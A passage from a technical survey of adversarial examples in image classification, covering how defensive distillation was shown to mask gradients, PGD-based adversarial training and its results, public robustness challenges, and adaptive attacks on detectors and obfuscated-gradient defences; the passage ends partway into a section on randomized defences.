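Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent protection came from the temperature. At T = 1, the second network also learns from soft labels, yet the attack succeeded almost as often as it did without distillation on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10.

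Distillation at T = 100 shrank the gradients so much that the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothness, but they were computing with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

A follow-up report seemed to confirm the defence. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, attacked MNIST networks with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at temperature T = 100.

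### Why the gradients vanished

The calculation behind the defence assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. During training the softmax receives the logits divided by T, and the cross-entropy loss still rewards a probability close to 1 for the correct class. The network can reach such a probability by making its logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The mean sum was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

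Setting the temperature back to 1 then removes the division but leaves the large logits. Suppose an ordinary network gives logits of 10, 4 and 1, and its distilled counterpart gives 1,000, 400 and 100. During training at T = 100, both sets produce the same probabilities. At T = 1, the distilled network's runner-up gets a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁶¹, and the third class gets about e⁻⁹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁹¹. A 32-bit computer stores both as exactly 0 and the winner's probability as exactly 1. (With 64-bit numbers it could store the runner-up's probability but not the third.)

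The gradients are also zero, because they contain the factor p·(1 − p), which is 0 once a probability p has rounded to 0 or 1. An attack that uses gradients to find which pixels would raise the probability of the second most likely class therefore computes zero for every pixel.

The network gives the same answers, because 1,000 is the largest of the new logits just as 10 was the largest of the old ones. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not move the boundaries between classes, so every adversarial example is still misclassified. A real distilled network is not an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, and could still be somewhat more robust. Measuring any such gain requires an attack that does not depend on the saturated softmax.

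Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restores the gradients. In a two-class network where the target class's logit is 14 below the other's, the slope of the target's probability is about 0.0000008 at T = 1 and 0.016 at T = 10. So for fixed logits, a higher temperature can increase a network's sensitivity, contrary to the original calculation.

Carlini and Wagner traced most of the earlier attacks' failures to the softmax. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used all relied on its output. L-BFGS no longer failed when it used a penalty based on logits.

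The original JSMA uses logits but still failed, for a different reason. It treats a change in any logit as equally important, even for a class that has no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, JSMA does not change the pixel, even though the increase of 15 has practically no effect on the probabilities. Distillation magnifies the logits, which makes this flaw far more damaging.

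### Attacking the distilled network directly

Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke the defense with only small repairs to JSMA, described in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short note that preceded their main paper. They divided the logits by T and took gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also changed the rule for ranking pixels and picked one pixel at a time instead of a pair. On MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

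The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network and changed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker.

For their main paper, Carlini and Wagner distilled new MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100 and ran their three stronger attacks. All three succeeded on every image. The mean distances for a randomly chosen target label were as follows.

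| Dataset and norm | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 13% to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances grew by about 80%, a measurable gain. Distillation is still a poor defence on CIFAR-10, because an L-infinity change of 0.023 is enough to defeat it. That is only about six steps on the 0 to 255 scale, less than the common budget of 8/255.

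Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. For the L2 attack, however, the correlation between the temperature and the mean distance to the adversarial examples it found was −0.05, practically zero. A higher temperature made the older JSMA attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

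### Going around the gradients

An attacker can also avoid the defended network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferring them. Carlini and Wagner did this with their L2 attack at high settings of κ. Transfer to an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 reached 100%, but only at κ = 40, compared with about 20 for an undefended network, so distillation made transfer harder without stopping it. They do not explain the difference, though it is consistent with the somewhat larger distances in the direct attacks.

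Four of the defence's five inventors also co-wrote *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which showed that an attacker can evade distillation by using an undefended substitute model. The paper called the underlying problem gradient masking, in which a defence removes the gradients that attacks use but does not correct the network's mistakes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later defined obfuscated gradients as a kind of gradient masking.

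Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, illustrate the problem using a classifier that returns its top label but no probabilities. A tiny change to an image usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still gets wrong every image it got wrong when it returned probabilities, and the attacker can find such images with a substitute model.

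*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only a model's final decisions, so masked gradients cannot hinder it. Tests with this attack also showed that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

### The inventors' response

The inventors accepted the main criticism. Goodfellow and Papernot write that distillation "accidentally" masks gradients, and that one-step adversarial training does the same. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that optimisation attacks and transfer attacks both defeat the original method, and they propose a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

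The new version adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs. Papernot and McDaniel make the training labels by running the first network 20 times on each image, with some neurons randomly switched off, and measuring how much the logits vary. The more they vary, the more of the label goes to the outlier class. With their chosen settings, an image with half the maximum variation gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". Another term in the training loss targets very small changes.

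On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one. It also correctly classified or marked as outliers a large share of fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 size below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work still succeeded at some confidence settings. Transferred examples did about as well as direct attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel take as a sign that the network no longer masks its gradients. The evidence is better than they had for the original defence, but they call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only one easy dataset.

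If saturation is the only reason attacks fail on distilled networks, dividing the logits by T should also make the fast gradient sign method work. Carlini and Wagner report that it does not and say they cannot explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report for this result, but that report describes no such division.

Whatever the reason the one-step attack failed, its failure is weak evidence of robustness. The 2016 test allowed every pixel to change by 0.3. On their own distilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean change of 0.18 for a random target and 0.25 for the hardest one. Adversarial examples typically existed well within the limit, but the one-step attack didn't find them.

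### Two tests for a new defence

Carlini and Wagner ask anyone who proposes a defence to do two things:

- attack the defended network directly with a powerful method, and establish robustness in the L2 norm at least;
- make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network, and show that they do not transfer to the defended one.

Carlini and Wagner single out L2 because they expect a defence that stops their L2 attack to stop the other two as well. Their expectation is plausible for the L0 attack, which uses the L2 attack in every round, but less clear for the L-infinity attack, which runs its own search. Robustness in one norm also guarantees little in another. A CIFAR-10 network that withstands every change of L2 size 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes only up to about 0.009, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount produces an L2 change of 0.5.

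The transfer test can expose a defence that only hides its gradients, but passing it does not prove robustness, because examples can fail to transfer for other reasons. The size of the change also matters. It grows with κ, and a large enough change can fool any classifier or even turn one digit into another.

In their earlier note, Carlini and Wagner also advise finding out why an attack failed, and this advice applies to both tests. JSMA's 0.45% success rate looked like strong evidence for distillation until they examined the logits.

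*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original figures, a fall from 95% to less than 0.5%, and calls this a "remarkable improvement". *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, cites Carlini's work and concludes that distillation is not enough on its own. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) revives the underlying idea, reporting that training at high temperatures gives "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient-based attacks. Saturated logits could produce the same result, so such a claim needs testing with attacks that work on rescaled logits or use no gradients.

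## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Papernot and colleagues designed defensive distillation and then measured its protection. Mądry and colleagues instead began by defining the protection they wanted as a mathematical objective, then trained networks to meet it. Their method, adversarial training, trains a network on new adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Later attacks broke defensive distillation completely but lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few percentage points.

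### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every image first:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make. For an L-infinity budget, S contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. Strictly, the average is an expected value over all the images the network might receive, and training estimates it from the images available.

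Solving the inner problem, the maximum inside the brackets, means attacking a network whose weights stay fixed. Solving the outer problem, the minimum, means training the network. The inner problem calls for a fixed-budget attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner's are minimum-norm attacks. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

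If the inner maximum is low enough, no allowed change will fool the network. With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, is low enough, because it means that the correct class has a probability above one half. If the largest possible loss for an image is 0.6, the network therefore classifies that image correctly under every change in S. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and an attack that reaches a loss of 0.6 shows only that the maximum is at least 0.6.

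Earlier methods also fit this objective. The fast gradient sign method, which researchers had already used to make training examples, tries to solve the inner maximization in one step. Training on these examples amounts to assuming that the loss is linear throughout the allowed set.

### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step and corrects the result each time:

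x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

Here x^t is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. In the L-infinity norm the projection is simple. It resets any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and does the same for values below 0 or above 1. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate. The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.)

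Suppose one value of a CIFAR-10 image starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The value can then range from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once, at the original image, while PGD recomputes it at every step and so can follow a loss that curves.

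The whole training procedure is short:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take K steps of PGD on each image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
6. Repeat with the next batch until the loss on altered images stops falling.

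On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. On MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Each PGD step requires a gradient computation, so training takes about eight gradient computations per batch on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training. The program runs PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass starts from a different random point anyway.

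The MNIST settings have a small flaw. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel at most 0.4, but its allowed range can be 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used larger steps of 0.015 at this budget so that every pixel could reach every permitted value.

### A case with an exact answer

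For a linear classifier, the attacker doesn't need PGD. The earlier example had 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a budget of 8/255 allowed the attacker to shift its score by 0.96. Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and call the label times the score the margin, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is

log(1 + exp(−margin))

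An image with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. This loss always rises as the margin falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers the margin most. If the limits at 0 and 1 don't get in the way, the smallest margin the attacker can reach is

margin − ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46, and the loss rises to 0.95. No change within the budget can raise it further.

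*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proves the matching formula for the L2 norm, which multiplies the budget by the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is about 0.55 here, so an L2 budget of 0.5 would lower the margin by 0.28 and leave the image correctly classified.

Substituting either formula into the objective removes the inner problem and leaves an ordinary minimisation over the weights. A deep network has no such formula. Its gradient with respect to the input changes from point to point, and its loss has many local maxima within the perturbation budget. PGD finds one of these maxima, with no guarantee that it is the highest.

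### Why training on the worst point can work

The fourth step of the loop treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one change attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with that change held fixed. A very small movement of the weights also moves the worst change, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum, so the gradient calculation can leave it out.

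Deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero, where the loss is not smooth. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still needs a true maximum. A point below the maximum can produce a useless direction, or none at all.

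PGD finds only local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of changes around the point PGD finds, so a training step at least lowers the loss on that adversarial example. This is weaker than lowering the worst-case loss.

A third difficulty arises when several changes to an input tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that moving against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step, however small, raises the worst-case loss.

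A classifier with a single input illustrates the problem. Its score is w·x, the image has label +1 and x = 0.02, and the attacker may move x by 0.03 in either direction. (Assume that pixel values are centred on zero, so that they can be negative.)

- At w = 0 the score is 0 whatever the attacker does. Every change ties for the worst, with a loss of 0.693.
- Suppose PGD returns the change −0.03, which makes the input −0.01. Training then pushes w below zero, because a negative weight gives this altered image a positive score.
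- At w = −1, the attacker can raise the input to 0.05, for a score of −0.05 and a loss of 0.718. The worst case has become worse.
- At w = +1, the attacker lowers the input to −0.01, and the loss is 0.698. This is also worse than at w = 0.

The weight was already at its best value, but training on one adversarial example moved it away. The corollary's proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then concludes that moving the opposite way must lower it. That conclusion fails at the bottom of a V-shaped loss, where moving in either direction raises the loss.

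The same example suggests why alternating between attack and training may never settle. If training finishes against one fixed change, the weight ends up far below zero. The attacker then reverses the change, and the next round of training drives the weight far above zero. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this alternation can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although their simple model has a unique and provably robust solution.

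*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says the flaw that Latorre and colleagues found comes from relying on a single adversarial example, since a step that helps against one may hurt against others. Their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several adversarial examples for each image. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling values between layers). Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

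The case for PGD training is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that the method works in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

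### Many maxima with similar losses

PGD training would work poorly if the strength of the adversarial examples PGD found depended largely on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested whether it did, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

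For each image and network, the final losses clustered in a narrow range, with no run far above the rest. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly from every starting point and levelled off after a few steps.

The runs reached different maxima, and the distances between them were close to the distance expected between random points in the allowed set, which is about 1.4 in L2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The directions from the original image to different maxima were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed much higher than at a random allowed point. The allowed set around an image thus contains many separate adversarial examples of roughly equal strength, and a single PGD run usually finds one of them.

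When a network's answer is close to changing, even a small difference in loss between PGD runs can decide whether an attack succeeds. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 91.8% with one start per image and 89.3% with 20, so about 2.5% of the images withstood the single run but not all 20.

### The first-order conjecture

Based on these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Such attacks are called first-order attacks, because a gradient is a first derivative. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, which proves systems secure against attackers with limited computing power rather than against every conceivable attacker.

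The conjecture does not prove robustness. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches such a maximum, the chance of reaching it from one start is probably below 0.003%. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, however, a region can contain an adversarial example and still be too small for random starts to hit. The evidence also comes from ten images, and the conjecture does not cover attackers who do not rely on gradients.

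The result of a PGD attack also depends on which loss it maximizes. A high cross-entropy loss usually means a wrong answer, but the point with the highest loss that PGD finds is not always the one most likely to change the label. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested PGD with several losses on defended CIFAR-10 networks and concluded that no single loss was reliable. Switching between cross-entropy and the Carlini and Wagner loss during a run lowered the measured robust accuracy by about one percentage point on average. Reports of robustness against PGD should therefore include the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

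### Network size and the strength of the training attack

The network's capacity, roughly how complicated a function it can represent, limits how far training can lower the worst-case loss. Even a good method for solving the min-max problem can therefore give a poor solution if the network's capacity is too low. For example, a straight line may separate two sets of points, while separating the boxes of allowed changes around those points requires a boundary that bends between them.

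On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. Small networks learned to classify digits well with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, they gave the same answer for every image. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 whatever the attacker does. If a small network cannot bring its worst-case loss below this, it does better by ignoring the image. Larger networks avoided this failure, and their worst-case loss kept falling as they grew.

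The budget can cause the same collapse. Sharma and Chen retrained the full-sized MNIST network at ten budgets.

| Training and test budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.38% | 99% | 98.16% | 11.35% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.53% | 92.65% | 91.14% | 11.35% |

The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so the network trained at 0.4 was almost certainly predicting "1" for every image. The results from 0.5 upwards were much the same. No classifier could do better at those budgets, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. This argument does not apply at 0.4, where the failure may be due to the network or the training procedure.

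The strength of the training attack also matters. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version with ten times as many filters in most layers. They trained each network in three ways and tested the results against perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
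| standard, fast gradient sign | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| wide, fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both networks trained on fast gradient sign examples classify images altered by that attack more accurately than unaltered ones, but PGD reduces their accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of changes, to which the network overfits. This is called label leaking, because the pattern of the change can reveal the correct label. When the allowed change is smaller, the loss is often nearly linear, so the one-step attack finds much the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable choice for training.

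Under PGD training on CIFAR-10, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. Capacity was clearly necessary on MNIST, where small networks failed outright, but the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect width alone to close the remaining gap.

### The original results

For their main results, Mądry and colleagues used the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, on MNIST. With ordinary training, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits but only 6.4% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained networks gave the following results.

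| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

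The attack in the fifth row, which Mądry and colleagues label "CW", runs PGD within a fixed budget and uses Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits as the loss. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's original attacks, it does not search for the smallest change, and it uses neither the constant c nor the tanh substitution. The results therefore show how the networks fare against a different loss, but not how they would have fared against Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack. On both datasets, this version was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy.

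In the last row, the attacker doesn't know the weights but trains a copy of the network in the same way. Copies trained without adversarial examples were far less useful to the attacker. PGD examples from such a copy left the CIFAR-10 network with 86.0% accuracy, almost as high as on unaltered images.

Mądry and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". An attacker who knows the weights can make the network misclassify nearly half of the images it would otherwise get right. But an ordinarily trained network of the same design is only 3.5% accurate under attack, so adversarial training adds more than 40 percentage points. These figures date from 2017, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now lists networks with more than 68% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

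### The public challenges

Anyone who tests their own defence may overlook the attack that breaks it. In *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore invited others to attack a network trained with their method. They released the code and the architecture but kept the weights secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, so anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. Each entry consisted of altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3.

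When this stage closed in October 2017, the best entry had reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. The second best, at 93.54%, came from Florian Tramèr, who adversarially trained three networks of his own and ran PGD against them. Madry and colleagues then released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. Their starting entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, left an accuracy of 89.62%. By August 2021, nearly four years later, the best attack had lowered this to 88.00%, or 162 more misclassified images out of 10,000. The leaderboard closed to new entries in May 2022.

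In *CIFAR10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set the same task for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. No black-box entry beat the organisers' own, which left the network with 63.39% accuracy. After they released the weights, PGD with 20 steps left it with 47.04%. Ten restarts lowered this to 45.21%, and the best attack of August 2018 lowered it to 44.71%. A year later, in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) lowered it to 44.03% by running PGD with a range of alternative losses. The same method left the MNIST network with 88.36% accuracy.

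These results support a modest form of the first-order conjecture. Some attacks were better than well-tuned PGD, but the gains were small on both datasets. One of them, Square Attack, lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25% without using gradients.

### What the MNIST network had learned

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect, and Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer had come to use only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(a·x − b) for each pixel x, where a and b are constants. It outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold and a rescaled brightness for the others.

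This removes much of the attacker's influence. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the filter outputs zero for a background pixel with value 0, even if the attacker raises it to the maximum of 0.3. An ink pixel with value 1 can fall to 0.7, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2 but leaves it above zero.

The network learned the thresholds from training alone. They work on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an ordinary network gives similar robustness without adversarial training. At a budget of 0.3, rounding undoes every change to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Pixel values in colour photographs don't cluster around two extremes, so the MNIST result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

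Thresholds do not fully explain the robustness, however. When Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into networks by hand, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

A defence based on thresholds should also be weak against an attacker who can change a few pixels by a large amount. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports this weakness. In the L0 and L2 norms, the changes needed to fool the network were as small as for undefended networks, and they made little sense to a human viewer. The network also classified unrecognisable images as digits with high confidence.

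Mądry and colleagues had reported the opposite for L2, with fairly good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. The choice of attack probably explains the disagreement. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which gets no gradient from a pixel below the threshold. Schott and colleagues also used attacks that rely only on the network's decisions, including the Boundary Attack and a new L0 attack. The new attack adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the mistake persists. In the L2 norm, the network's gradients were masked to some extent, though nobody had designed it that way.

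A budget of 0.3 also favors the network, because its accuracy drops sharply just above 0.3, the value used in training. Schott and colleagues compared it with their own classifier, which rounds the pixels and then applies a separate learned model of how each digit looks. The adversarially trained network did better at 0.3, but their classifier would have done better at 0.35.

Sharma and Chen dropped the L-infinity limit and attacked the network with EAD, an extension of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. They made the examples on three undefended networks and transferred them to this one. At a high confidence setting, 98.5% of the targeted examples succeeded, and the changes had a mean L2 size of 7.7. At a low setting, 39.9% of the untargeted examples succeeded, with a mean L2 size of 2.6.

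Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but they judged this from sample pictures, and an L2 change of 7.7 on a digit is large. In both cases the mean L-infinity change was 0.8 or more, well outside the budget the network was trained for. The attack therefore doesn't refute the original claim, but it is evidence that an L-infinity budget excludes many changes a person reading the digit might tolerate.

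An even simpler way to go outside the perturbation budget is to rotate the image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rotating a digit by 20 degrees before a gradient attack was enough to evade both the adversarially trained network and the one with rounded inputs.

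## How defences are tested: obfuscated gradients, adaptive attacks and standard benchmarks

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack did not find one. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Defensive distillation, for instance, kept the attacks of its day from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 re-tested 32 defences and detection methods, and at least partly defeated 30 of them. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. The attacker has the easier task because a single successful method is enough to disprove the defender's claim that none will work.

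### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Defences meant to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing, so some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Some train a second network to recognise altered images, while others look for statistical differences between altered and natural images.

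Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but not its parameters, and has to attack a substitute and rely on transfer.

Six of the ten methods did much worse than claimed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

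One of the detectors adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class digit classifier and trains it on adversarial examples with that label. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of new examples that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had made against the original network. When they ran the same attack directly on the eleven-class network, it succeeded on every image, and the mean change to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

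Another method leaves the classifier alone and adds a separate detector, so the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one. They kept the classifier's logits and added one more:

extra logit = (D + 1) · (highest classifier logit)

Here D is the detector's raw score, which is positive for images it rejects. Suppose the classifier's logits are 8, 5 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is 12, the highest of the four, and the combined network outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra logit is 4 and the network outputs the first class. This works as long as the classifier's highest logit is positive. An image that the combined network assigns to an ordinary wrong class has therefore evaded the detector as well as being misclassified. The L2 attack succeeded on every image, with a mean change of 2.31.

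Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is nearly linear, so a single value of their constant c works throughout the search. They warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

The detectors had learned to recognise adversarial examples from particular attacks, and an attacker who knew what they detected could evade them. Results on MNIST were also a poor guide to results on harder data. To catch 70% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, the two detectors described here had to reject 40% of natural images.

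### Shattered gradients and a stand-in for the backward pass

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially, within each defence's own threat model. They distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients and give a way to overcome each.

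Gradients are shattered when part of the defence has no useful slope. A network computes its answer layer by layer in a forward pass. A backward pass then computes the gradient by multiplying the layers' slopes in reverse order, so if one layer's slope is zero, the gradient is also zero.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a slight increase in the original pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the forward pass with the real defence, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that blocks the gradient with a similar smooth function. For rounding, the simplest replacement leaves the pixel unchanged. If increasing the rounded pixel would increase the loss, the attack increases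 the original pixel. After a few steps the pixel passes 0.45, and its rounded value jumps to 0.5.

The resulting gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The smooth replacement usually has to be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% with adversarial training added. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same pixel value and rises steadily. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the combination.

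Adversarial training without the encoding does considerably better than 30%. The combined network had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

### Random gradients and averaging

Some defences randomly change the image or the network each time they run. The gradient then differs between runs, so an attack that computes it only once may follow a direction that helps only against that run's random changes.

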